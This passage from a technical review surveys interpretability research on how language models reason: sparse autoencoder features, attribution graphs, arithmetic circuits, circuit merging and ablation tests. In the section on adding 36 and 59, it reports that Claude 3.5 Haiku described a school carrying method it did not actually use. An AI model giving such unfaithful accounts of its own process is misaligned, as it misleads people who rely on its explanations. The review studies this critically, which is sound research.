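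This seems to conflict with Ward and colleagues' finding that the base model already has a direction closely resembling the reasoning model's backtracking vector. However, a direction can exist in the activations without having its own entry in a dictionary. The test also missed at least 40% of the 46 features even in the model they came from.

Other researchers select features differently. *Resa* counts those that are active mainly on the markers for the start and end of thinking in the prompt. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) picks features by how they change the probabilities of output words. In two models, 61% and 52% of the features picked this way could control a reasoning strategy, compared with 33% and 27% of those picked by ReasonScore. This method therefore finds better controls, but a feature selected because it promotes certain words may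 have little other effect.

### Reasoning or typical words?

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that the training itself favours features for words. Suppose activations during reasoning have two parts. One comes from a recurring word such as "wait" and always lies along the same direction. The other covers everything that differs between one piece of reasoning and the next, and it spreads over many directions. If the directions in the dictionary are at right angles and have length 1, the penalty reduces the amount x along each of them as follows:

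amount kept = max(|x| − λ/2, 0)

If λ/2 is 0.5 and "wait" contributes 3 along its direction, the autoencoder keeps 2.5. If the varying part also has a length of 3 but spreads evenly over 100 directions, it contributes 0.3 along each one, so the autoencoder keeps none of it. Ma and colleagues prove that the part of this contribution that the autoencoder keeps shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows.

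The argument depends on pieces of reasoning sharing no direction other than the one for the word. If a model marked every deduction along one direction, the autoencoder would keep that direction as easily as the one for "wait". Experiments are needed to find out whether models do this.

Ma and colleagues set three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature. It must be much more active on reasoning than on other text, not respond to other text that merely contains typical reasoning phrases, and stay active on reworded reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer, dataset and ranking method, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning traces from ordinary web text.

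For the second condition, Ma and colleagues inserted a few of the tokens that activated each feature most into passages of web text. In the main experiments, this significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, including small effects and counting the most successful of several ways of inserting the tokens. The effect was large for 23% to 66% of the features. One of the models was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with Galichin and colleagues' own autoencoder, where the tokens activated 77 of the 100 features on one dataset and 59 on the other. But Ma and colleagues chose these features by their own method, so the result isn't a direct test of the 46.

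They then examined features that had not responded to the inserted tokens. They used Gemini 3 Pro to generate a guess about what each feature detected and, in up to ten rounds, two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning that should activate the feature, and rewordings of real reasoning that should not. None of the 248 features passed, nor did any of the 117 tested in three other models. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

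This test is demanding because Gemini could keep searching until it found exceptions, and a useful feature may well have some. Running the same procedure on features with an undisputed meaning, such as one for a particular city, would show how many of them pass. The test also examines features one at a time, and Ma and colleagues accept that information about reasoning could be spread across many features.

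The steering experiment adds little. Strengthening one of the features in Gemma-3-12B cut its GPQA score from 37.9% to 13.6%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the steering probably disrupted the model's output in general.

The best reply to the criticism is that a feature for a word may still matter to the reasoning, because the words a model writes become input to its later steps. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) reports that steering DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with a feature for expressions of surprise improved its accuracy, and it used randomly chosen features for comparison. Ma and colleagues allow for such effects, but they object to calling the feature a representation of reasoning when it may only make the model write a word that tends to lead to more checking.

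Single tokens may also be the wrong unit of analysis. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) encodes a whole step at once and gives the decoder the preceding steps as context, so the features only need to represent what the new step adds. These features could still capture a step's typical wording, so they would need the same tests.

### Moving features into direct answers

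Another way to test features is to copy them from one run into another. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, gave GSM8K problems to two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, with and without three worked examples in the prompt. They recorded the layer 2 activation at the last token of the prompt and decomposed it into sparse features. They then copied some feature strengths from the run with examples into the run without them, and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer changed.

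In Pythia-2.8B, copying the two features that differed most between the runs raised the log-probability by over 2.5, roughly a twelvefold increase in probability. Copying more features gave slightly smaller gains. In Pythia-70M, copying features did not reliably help and often lowered the log-probability, by about 8 in one setting.

Chen and colleagues also copied randomly chosen features, and in the larger model this often worked better than copying those that differed most. If the useful information were in a few features, a random choice should almost always miss them, because twenty features drawn from a dictionary of about 10,000 have a 0.2% chance of including any particular one. They conclude that the information is distributed over many moderately active features.

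Most features in a sparse dictionary are inactive in any given run, so copying twenty at random should usually change almost nothing. If the output still improves a lot, the improvement may instead come from replacing the activation with the autoencoder's approximation of it. Passing the activation through the autoencoder without copying any features would test this. The researchers also trained a separate autoencoder for each kind of prompt, and it isn't clear how they matched features between the two dictionaries.

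They also argue that worked examples make the larger model's computation more modular. Their evidence is that fewer neurons were active and that the features were easier to describe. But activations can be sparse without the computation having separable or reusable parts. The descriptions also scored close to zero on the correlation between a feature's real activations and those predicted from its description, averaging 0.056 with worked examples and −0.013 without.

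The choice of models is a bigger problem. Pythia-2.8B is a small model without reasoning training, and the study doesn't report how many GSM8K problems it solves. Wei and colleagues found that worked reasoning helped 2022 models only at around 100 billion parameters. An answer can become twelve times as likely and still be very unlikely. The examples may also have made numbers in general more likely, which could be checked by measuring the probability of wrong answers.

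The activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so they can't show what happens during a chain of thought. But the study shows that a prompt with worked examples changes early activations in a way that can affect the answer. Supporting the study's claim about modular reasoning would require a model that can solve the problems.

### Kinds of step in the middle layers

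In September 2026, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, took the opposite route and started from labelled steps. They collected correct solutions to mathematics and science problems from Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-31B. GPT-5 divided these into passages and assigned each to one of eight operations:

- extracting information from the problem
- translating it into formal notation
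- decomposing the goal into subproblems
- recalling a formula or rule
- deducing a conclusion
- manipulating an equation
- doing arithmetic
- stating the final answer

On a sample of 84 passages, GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human annotators 76% of the time.

The researchers compressed the activations to the seven dimensions that best separated the operations. For each operation, they then computed a difference-of-means direction by subtracting the mean activation of all other passages from the mean for passages of that kind. They tested these directions on new passages. The score is the chance that a random passage of the right kind lies further along the direction than a random passage of another kind, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores were highest in the middle layers.

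A passage's words and position also indicate its operation, since final answers come last and often contain "therefore". So the researchers trained classifiers on position alone and on words alone.

| Information used | Qwen3-8B | Gemma4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the solution | 0.718 | 0.751 |
| Words | 0.849 | 0.802 |
| Activations | 0.937 | 0.899 |

The directions also worked on passages with vocabulary typical of a different operation, scoring 0.919 for Qwen3-8B and 0.884 for Qwen2.5-7B. Among passages from similar positions, scores ranged from 0.916 to 0.973. The same word had different activations depending on the operation it appeared in. These activations overlapped in early layers and gradually separated in the middle layers.

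These controls rule out the simplest version of Ma and colleagues' objection, that the activations reflect only typical words. They also bear on the assumption in Ma and colleagues' proof. A plain difference of averages, without the compression to seven dimensions, still scored 0.938 for Qwen3-8B, so passages of the same kind do share a direction. The two studies are compatible because a direction computed from labels can combine many sparse features, none of which would count as a reasoning feature by itself.

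However, the word-only classifiers ignored word order. GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the text, so a good enough reader can identify the operation from the text. The activations may represent the kind of passage the model is writing, much as they represent its language or tone, without that representation helping the model carry out the step.

In solutions with wrong final answers, the directions scored 0.955 on passages containing a factual error and 0.971 on comparable passages without one. The difference was clearest for deduction and arithmetic and almost absent for recall. This suggests that a model can represent a passage as a deduction even when the deduction is invalid.

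To find out where the information comes from, Jeong and colleagues blocked the first token of each passage from attending to the 30 tokens before it. The activation at that token then had a smaller component along the direction for its operation. This suggests that the model uses the preceding reasoning to represent the kind of step it is starting. But blocking attention could also weaken the signal by disturbing the activation. The researchers tried blocking a random earlier stretch of text, but too few passages were suitable for a conclusive result.

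Jeong and colleagues also kept the written text fixed, so their experiment doesn't show that these directions influence which operation comes next. Testing that would require changing the direction just before a step begins, for example from deduction to recall, and checking whether the model then recalls a formula. They did not try to steer the model.

### Word meanings that change during a trace

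All these methods assume that a direction means the same thing throughout a solution. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) studies a task where the meanings of words have to change. In BlocksWorld, a model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks using four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. Mystery BlocksWorld has the same rules but misleading names. For example, "attack" may mean pick up and "feast" may mean unstack. The reasoning model QwQ-32B solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles but only about a third of the puzzles that used this set of names.

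The researchers made up further sets of names. QwQ did worst with names from another coherent activity, such as "plant", "harvest", "nurture" and "prune", solving only 5% of the puzzles. It solved nearly half with some unrelated names. The names' usual meanings seem to interfere, especially when they fit together.

To track the meanings, Kharlapenko and colleagues averaged the model's activations on each action's name at different points in the reasoning, which was often longer than 15,000 tokens. They subtracted the average over all four actions to isolate what was specific to each. Over roughly the first 7,000 tokens, the activations for "attack" became more like those for the words that meant "pick up" in other sets of names, and less like those for the other actions. Around the same point, QwQ typically moved from examining single actions to combining them into plans.

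QwQ's base model showed almost the same change when it read QwQ's traces, only a little more slowly. So the model could already adapt a word's meaning to its context before reasoning training. The training makes the model write enough text for the adaptation to happen.

To test whether the adapted meanings help, the researchers inserted them early in the reasoning, between tokens 1,500 and 2,500. At each action's name, they mixed the current activation h with the later representation v and restored the original length:

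new h = ⅔h + ⅓v, rescaled to the length of h

Representations averaged over all the sets of names raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points at layer 20 and 1.4 points at layer 40, while random vectors at layer 20 lowered it by 0.4 points. The "attack" names gave a gain of 11 points, but this was the best result from four layers. The averages are weak evidence because the lowest p-value across the eight tested combinations of layer and representation was 0.021.

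Two other experiments support the same conclusion. Replacing the activations at the names with averaged representations worked better when each action got its own representation than when the researchers shuffled them. Subtracting the adapted representations lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting shuffled ones. But in a smaller exploratory test, inserting shuffled representations in later layers also improved accuracy, a result the researchers can't fully explain.

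These results could fit a fixed set of features if the word comes to activate different ones. The model may have a permanent feature for picking something up and gradually activate it at the word "attack", while features for violence fade. In support of this, the adapted representations resembled those that QwQ formed for the real action names while solving ordinary BlocksWorld puzzles.

The model might instead create a new direction for the puzzle that no dictionary trained on other text would contain. A sparse autoencoder would then have to approximate it with many loosely related features or leave it in the reconstruction error. Running the same autoencoder on "attack" early and late in a trace could distinguish the two cases. The reconstruction error should grow if the model is building a new direction and stay about the same if it is only switching between existing features.

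## How features and circuits combine into longer computations

A feature for deduction or multiplication is useful only if it can combine with other features. Researchers call this *composition*, but they use the word in at least three senses.

*Adding* means that one activation contains several features. Partway through computing (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, a model might add a direction for "the running total is 21" to one for "double it". *Chaining* means that one feature's output becomes another's input, as when "21" and "double it" together activate "42". *Reuse* means that a circuit for a simple task also works inside a harder one, so the components that answer "4 + 17 =" would also do the sum inside the brackets.

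Adding is easy to find because every component of a transformer writes to the residual stream by addition. It supports the composition hypothesis only if researchers can change one of the added features while the others keep working. Demonstrating chaining requires evidence that one feature activates another, and demonstrating reuse requires evidence that the same components matter in both tasks.

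### How researchers build an attribution graph

The main tool for studying chaining is the attribution graph, which Ameisen and colleagues build in four steps.

1. They train a *cross-layer transcoder* to stand in for the feed-forward layers. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that feed-forward layer and all later ones.
2. They fit this substitute to a single prompt. They copy the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original model's run, and add an *error node* wherever the features fail to reproduce a feed-forward output. On that prompt, the substitute now gives exactly the original output.
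3. They calculate how strongly each active feature influences each later one.
4. They prune the graph, keeping the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output. This typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains.

The third step is simple because fixing the attention patterns makes the influence between features linear:

influence of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

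input to t = sum of all influences on t

The weight combines every direct route from s to t, through the residual stream and the attention heads. A feature becomes active only if its total input passes a threshold. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has a threshold of 2.5, and gets 2.0 from a "Texas" feature and 1.2 from a "say a capital" feature (invented values). The sum of 3.2 activates it, but neither input would alone. A chain can therefore combine two pieces of information even though the influences only add up.

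Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so researchers group similar features by hand and draw a simpler diagram.

The graph shows what information an attention head moved, but not why the head attended to those positions. That is a serious gap for the control hypothesis, since fetching the right result is part of choosing the next step. Error nodes also have no inputs, so the graph can't trace anything that passes through them. The substitute model may reach the same output by a different mechanism from the original model's, so researchers check each graph by intervening on the original.

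### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter.

In one example, when prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin" without mentioning Texas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside this two-step route.

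The researchers tested the graph by suppressing one group of features at a time in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features but hardly affected the Texas features. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

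This is good evidence for chaining because changing the middle step changes the answer as expected if the model chains the steps. The evidence comes from only one prompt, but the later J-space experiments found the same kind of effect across dozens of two-step questions.

Another experiment tested whether features combine by addition. Researchers asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, then replaced its "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym in the right language all three times. Replacing the language features instead changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The operation and language features are both active at the last token, so the model can combine them there and researchers can still change them separately. However, the synonym features had to be about four times their normal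 strength before the answer changed.

The French version of this prompt also shows the method's limitation. The graph can't trace a crucial influence of the "opposite" features on the "large" features, because this influence seems to work by changing which positions the attention heads attend to.

### Two routes to 36 + 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. In the approximate path, features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92". In the other path, which handles only the last digit, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 lead to a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, which then leads to "the sum ends in 5". Together, the paths give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

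Each of the two paths is a short chain, and their outputs add together to select one number.

When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for its answer to this version of the question contained the same parallel paths, but not the school method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. The model wrote this unfaithful description after its answer. If it had written 6 + 9 = 15 first, it could have used that step, so the case doesn't show that written arithmetic is generally unfaithful.

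The table feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that contains no explicit sums, including a table of costs, a list of astronomical measurements and a list of academic references. One of the references was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The feature was active just before the year. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected from 9 + 9 = 18.

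The *Polymer* experiment is evidence that the model reuses a small component. Something else in the network has to recognise that the context calls for addition and supply the two numbers, and Lindsey and colleagues leave that mechanism to future work.

They also traced (4 + 5) * 3, which is close to the running example. The features for 4 + 5 had two opposing effects. By default they promoted the answer "9", but together with features for the type of expression, they also activated later features that use 9 as an intermediate value to reach 27. If this is right, the model uses the same adder for both problems, and the expression-type features determine how the sum is used. The researchers call this graph suggestive, and the intervention on the *Polymer* reference is stronger evidence for reuse.

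### From a bag of heuristics to a shared adder

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) gave an earlier account of arithmetic in language models that makes a reusable adder unlikely. According to the paper, the model adds with a "bag of heuristics" instead of a general procedure. Many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within some range, a result with a certain remainder, or two equal numbers. Each neuron slightly raises the probability of the answers that fit its pattern, and the right answer gets the most total support. Some neurons that mattered for the answers didn't fit any of the patterns.

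This composition works by addition, with almost no chaining. The account matches part of the Claude graph, where "near 92" and "ends in 5" are patterns of this kind. But it leaves open whether the neurons form an organised system and whether the model uses the same neurons in other tasks. Studies from 2026 have tested both questions.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February, rather than counting around a circle of twelve months.

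The researchers showed this by copying activations from one task to another, but only along the directions that carry the result. When they copied the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied the result of a months question into a plain sum, the model gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. It never answered with a month. When the model had named the wrong month, the copied activation still produced the correct sum 63% of the time, so in those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

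The model represents the sum n by its position on several circles, each with a different period T:

position = (cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)), for T = 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100

The circle for T = 10 works like a dial with ten marks. Numbers such as 4, 14 and 24 share a position, which gives the last digit. The circle for T = 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and circles with larger periods give the rough size. The circles also explain the answers that were 100 too high. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle.

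Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that feed-forward layer, perform most of this computation. They form one group per period, and each group's outputs sum to a vector pointing to the correct position on that period's circle. For 18 + 4, the T = 10 group's total points to 2 and the T = 2 group's total points to "even". Switching off the two neurons in the T = 2 group shifted probability from the correct answer to neighbouring numbers.

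Switching off all 28 neurons cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off the rest of the neurons in that layer instead left accuracy at 86%. Apart from one outlier, every neuron the researchers identified for months, weekdays or hours was also among the 28.

This is the strongest evidence so far for reuse in a pretrained model, and it also supports adding and chaining. The circles add up in one activation, and the sum then becomes the input to a conversion. Individually, the neurons still look like heuristics, since a neuron that responds to every fifth number detects a remainder. But they work together as a general adder, which the older account left out. However, the result covers one model and fairly small sums, and Feucht and colleagues don't know how 14 becomes February. They also had to use ten times the normal strength to change the answer by moving the sum around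 the circles, so later layers may use other information too.

The neurons for arithmetic also seem to be shared across problem formats. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave Llama-3-8B the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. Accuracy differed a lot between formats, and the model got 97% of multiplications right in code but only 65% in word problems. Yet the neurons that mattered most overlapped across all three formats, and removing the shared ones damaged the answers far more than removing random neurons.

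The researchers then took problems the model solved in one format but not another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the model using a different one.

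Those percentages make the repair look more informative than it is. The researchers copied activations from the last token in the later layers, where a probe can already read the answer, so they may have copied only the finished answer. That would show that the model delivers answers through the same neurons in all formats, but not that it calculates them in the same way. The patterns assigned to the neurons were also only moderately stable across formats. On average, 31% of the shared neurons had exactly the same set in all three.

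*Assign and Add* (2026) found that a transformer trained on modular addition uses the same adding circuit whether the prompt gives the numbers directly or through variables. Attention finds the values, and later components add them. This resembles the iteration heads, where one part fetches a digit and a separate part updates the state.

Training doesn't always produce circles, though. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that circles emerge in models trained from scratch on addition when the answer has to be written in several tokens. Each token then requires a sum modulo 1,000, so the model has to work with remainders. When the answer is a single token, several strategies work, and whether circles emerge depends on the training algorithm.

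Claude was wrong when it said it carried the 1 to add 36 and 59, but models may use something closer to this school method for longer sums. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, reviews work on ten-digit addition in which wrong answers tend to be off by one. The proposed explanation is that the model has an internal signal for the carry, and noise sometimes pushes this signal over the boundary between two digits.

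### Graphs of correct and faulty steps

The work described so far concerns answers produced without written steps. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov et al., 2025) examines whether attribution graphs differ between correct and faulty written steps. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct worked through logical expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K word problems, and the researchers computed a graph at the last token of each step. They kept steps only up to the first error, because it is unclear whether a later step that builds on a mistake counts as correct.

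They summarised each graph with statistics such as the number of active features, their activation strength, the density of connections, and the model's certainty about the next token. They then trained a classifier to predict from these statistics whether the step was wrong.

The statistics had clearly different but overlapping distributions for correct and faulty steps. Faulty steps clustered densely within the range of correct ones, while some regions contained only correct steps. It is therefore easier to identify a step as probably correct from its graph than to prove that it is faulty.

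The table gives the percent chance that a random faulty step gets a higher error score than a random correct one, so 50 is no better than guessing. The second column gives the best result from methods that don't use graphs.

| Tested on | Best other method | Trained on logic | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 58.8 | 75.9 | 61.6 | 45.8 | 65.2 |
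| Arithmetic | 76.5 | 69.6 | 92.5 | 55.1 | 90.5 |
| GSM8K | 62.6 | 44.4 | 57.0 | 70.2 | 70.6 |

The classifier's arithmetic score of 92.5 is high, but only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong. At a setting that catches 95% of errors, the classifier also flags 37% of correct steps. Among 10,000 steps, it would catch 114 of 120 errors and wrongly flag about 3,700 correct steps.

A classifier trained on one kind of problem did poorly on the others, in two cases worse than guessing. Zhao and colleagues conclude that failures in different tasks produce different patterns of computation. The classifier's cut-off could be a simpler explanation. Word problems and bare expressions probably differ in how many features they activate and how certain the model is, so a cut-off that works for one may be wrong for the other even if the errors are similar. Training on all three kinds would solve this,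 since the classifier could learn a cut-off for each. Shen and colleagues' detector of unfaithful reasoning had a similar problem.

The classifier may detect difficulty as well as error. When the researchers used the graph from the end of the previous step, before the model had written the step being judged, the score was still 86.0 on arithmetic and unchanged on GSM8K. Part of the signal must therefore exist before the mistake does. Problem length doesn't fully explain this signal, because the classifier still outperformed the other methods among arithmetic problems with the same number of operations.

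There is only weak evidence that faulty steps have differently connected graphs, which is the important question for the composition hypothesis. Leaving out connection statistics lowered the arithmetic score only from 92.5 to 90.9, while leaving out statistics on the strength and influence of single features lowered it to 88.3.

The researchers also corrected two errors by editing features. Given 7 * ((5 + 9) + 7), the model computed 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 7 by 14 too early and ended with 105. A feature associated with multiplication was unusually active at that point. When the researchers set it to zero, the model added 7 to 14 before multiplying and got the correct answer, 147. The model also answered −42 for −(5 + 4 * 9), and strengthening a multiplication feature led it to the correct answer, −41.

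These edits changed which operation the model wrote next, so they are relevant to control flow as well as chaining. But the first feature was in the last layer, where it may do little more than promote the word "Multiply". Without that word, the model would have written its next choice, which happened to be right. Testing the same edit on many problems, including ones where multiplying is correct, would show whether the feature has a larger role.

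### Merging circuits for simple operations

If circuits are reusable parts, related tasks should share them, and combining two circuits should combine their abilities. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2025) tested this in a 58-million-parameter transformer trained to perform ten operations on strings of symbols. For the string A B C, for example, *copy* gives A B C, *echo* gives A B C C, *repeat* gives A B C A B C, and *reverse* gives C B A.

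For each operation, the researchers searched for the smallest set of activations that could perform it with all others fixed at their average values. The resulting circuits kept between 13% of the activations (for copy) and 39% (for placing one string before another).

Some circuits could also do related tasks. The repeat circuit copied correctly 90% of the time, as one would expect if repeating includes copying. But the copy circuit never repeated correctly, so whatever makes the model copy twice lies outside that circuit.

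Mondorf and colleagues also found that the circuits overlapped, with most pairs sharing 20% to 30% of their combined activations. The circuits for reverse and *swap*, which exchanges the first and last symbols, shared 42%, compared with about 9% for two random sets of activations of the same size. Yet the reverse circuit did the swap task correctly only 1% of the time, so two circuits can overlap heavily even when one can't do the other's task.

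The merged repeat and reverse circuits did the echo task 78% of the time, while the repeat circuit alone did it 6% of the time and the reverse circuit never did. The full model had already learned to echo, so the merged circuit may have worked because it contained enough of the existing echo circuit, rather than because two parts combined into a new skill. Mondorf and colleagues also suggest that merging shifts the activations towards a task the model already knows.

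Merging also destroyed abilities. Accuracy on the reverse task fell from 96% with the reverse circuit alone to 10% with the merged circuit. If the circuits were separate modules, adding one would leave the other working. Part of the interference may come from the method, which replaced everything outside the merged circuit with average values from the repeat task. The study supports reuse in the limited sense that a harder task's circuit can contain a simpler task's circuit. A more direct test would give the model a nested instruction, such as reversing an echoed string, and check whether the model needs both circuits to follow it.

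### Circuits formed by training on written steps

Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, examined how written steps affect the circuits a model learns. They trained two versions of an eight-layer transformer on invented facts, structured like "Dallas is in Texas" and "the capital of Texas is Austin", and on questions that combine two such facts. One version learned to give only the final answer, and the other learned to write the middle item first.

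The researchers held back two sets of questions. The *in-distribution* set used facts that the model had also seen combined with other facts. The *out-of-distribution* set used facts that the model had seen only on their own.

Without written steps, the model learned to solve the in-distribution questions only after training for far longer than it took to fit the training data. It never learned to solve the out-of-distribution ones, even after millions of training steps. With written steps, it was nearly perfect on in-distribution questions after about 4,000 training steps, and later on out-of-distribution questions too.

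The logit lens and activation patching revealed a two-stage circuit. In the first forward pass, the model retrieves the first fact, and the middle item (here, Texas) becomes readable at layer 3, or at layer 5 for out-of-distribution questions. The model then outputs "Texas". In the second pass, it uses that written "Texas" and the word for the second relation, but not "Dallas", to retrieve Austin.

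Without written steps, Texas appears only at layer 5, and the remaining layers have to find its capital. This probably explains the failure on new combinations. If the model has only seen a fact on its own and stores it in the early layers, the later layers can't look it up in the same pass. Writing "Texas" feeds it back in at the first layer, so the same components can do both lookups. In support of this, Yao and colleagues found that the trained model could still reach the final answer without writing the middle item when they ran its layers twice in a row.

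The experiment supports the idea that the model chains the two steps through the written text and uses the same lookup for both. Finding two stages is less of a discovery, because the researchers trained the model to write two items and each one requires its own pass. They also suggest that finding Texas at layer 3 helps by leaving more layers for the second fact, but this should hardly matter once the model writes "Texas". Two layers were enough to learn the task with written steps, which is consistent with this.

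The model was also largely unaffected when up to about a fifth of the training solutions had a wrong final item. Errors in both the middle and final items did much more damage, even when only 5% to 10% of the solutions contained them. A wrong middle item gives the model a bad example of the first lookup and makes it learn the second from the wrong starting point.

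## Whether the parts are separate

The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B help the model add plain numbers, months and hours. If these neurons form a separate part, removing them should damage all three kinds of addition and leave unrelated abilities, such as logic, intact. An experimenter therefore has to measure at least two abilities after the removal, but many studies of reasoning heads and features measure only the ability that the part is supposed to serve.

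### Double dissociation

The standard test comes from research on brain damage. Some people with damage to the language areas lose much of their language but can still do arithmetic. Neuroscientists call this a *dissociation*. By itself it is weak evidence for separate parts, because one ability may be more fragile, so that any damage would affect it first.

A *double dissociation* rules this out. Damaging part A harms task 1 but not task 2, and damaging part B does the reverse. The accuracies in this table are invented.

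| Condition | Arithmetic | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 90% | 90% |
| Part A removed | 40% | 88% |
| Part B removed | 86% | 45% |
| Random parts of the same size removed | 88% | 89% |

Removing only part A wouldn't show whether arithmetic is just more fragile than logic. If it were, removing part B should also have hurt arithmetic more, and it didn't. The last row shows that the amount of damage doesn't explain the losses either.

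Researchers sometimes combine the two halves into one number:

interaction = (harm to arithmetic − harm to logic, with A removed) + (harm to logic − harm to arithmetic, with B removed)

In the table, this is (50 − 2) + (45 − 4) = 89 points. A positive total doesn't guarantee a double dissociation. If removing part B lowered both scores by 10 points, the second bracket would be zero, but the total would still be 48.

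*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) tested language-specific neurons in 17 models by removing those that mattered most for Chinese or for English, then measuring how well the models predicted sentences in each language. Removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in every model. The English half of the test was unreliable, yet the interaction between the neurons removed and the language tested was significantly positive in all 17 models. Choosing the neurons by a different method reversed the asymmetry between the languages, so the asymmetry may reflect the method more than the models.

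### Language units and reasoning units

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a procedure that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They gave language models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and recorded every number in the residual stream after each layer. They called each number a unit, so a model with 32 layers and vectors of length 4,096 has 131,072 units. They defined the "language units" as the 1% whose activity was most reliably higher for sentences than for made-up words.

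They then removed these units from ten models. The table gives the average score on three language benchmarks for five of them. The scores for random units are averages over three draws.

| Model | Intact | Language units removed | Random units removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 69.7 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 77.7 | 41.0 | 76.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 76.0 | 45.1 | 74.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | 75.8 | 36.9 | 72.9 |
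| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.1 | 55.9 | 76.1 |

With its language units removed, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool", but with random units removed instead, it still wrote that the fox jumps over the lazy dog.

In Gemma-2B, removing 46 units lowered the average from 69.7 to 45.4, while removing 46 random ones made almost no difference. Such a large effect from so few units is suspicious. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) argues that the procedure may have picked out outliers, units whose values are unusually large. Setting these to zero would disrupt the network whatever their function. Random draws would rarely include an outlier, so the comparison with random units can't rule this out. A better control would remove units that are just as active but don't distinguish sentences from made-up words.

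AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for reasoning units in the same way, by comparing hard sums such as 151 + 192 with easy ones such as 7 + 15. They tested these units on multiple-choice questions from the MATH benchmark, where guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Intact | Reasoning units removed | Random units removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 40.3 | 32.1 | 41.6 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 36.7 | 32.9 | 35.5 |
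| Llama-2-13B | 29.4 | 25.5 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.8 | 35.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.8 | 39.8 | 39.4 |

The researchers found evidence of specialised reasoning units only in the first three of these models, out of ten tested. Removing the reasoning units from Qwen2.5-3B lowered its score by nine points, but removing random units as a control lowered it just as much, so the drop is not evidence that the reasoning units are specialised.

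Even the three positive cases are doubtful. AlKhamissi and colleagues expected units for demanding thought to matter more on harder questions, and they report this pattern in all three models. But with those units removed, Phi-3.5-Mini lost 14 points on the easiest questions and fewer than 5 on the hardest. It had scored only 32% on the hardest questions before the removal, so it had little room to fall. Llama-2-13B was barely above guessing even with its units intact.

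This approach also can't easily produce a double dissociation. A person who has lost language can still work on a written equation or a puzzle made of shapes, but a language model receives every task as text. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that without its language units, the model can't understand any question. They tested the reasoning units only on mathematics, so it isn't known whether removing them would leave language intact.

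### Memorisation, arithmetic and logic

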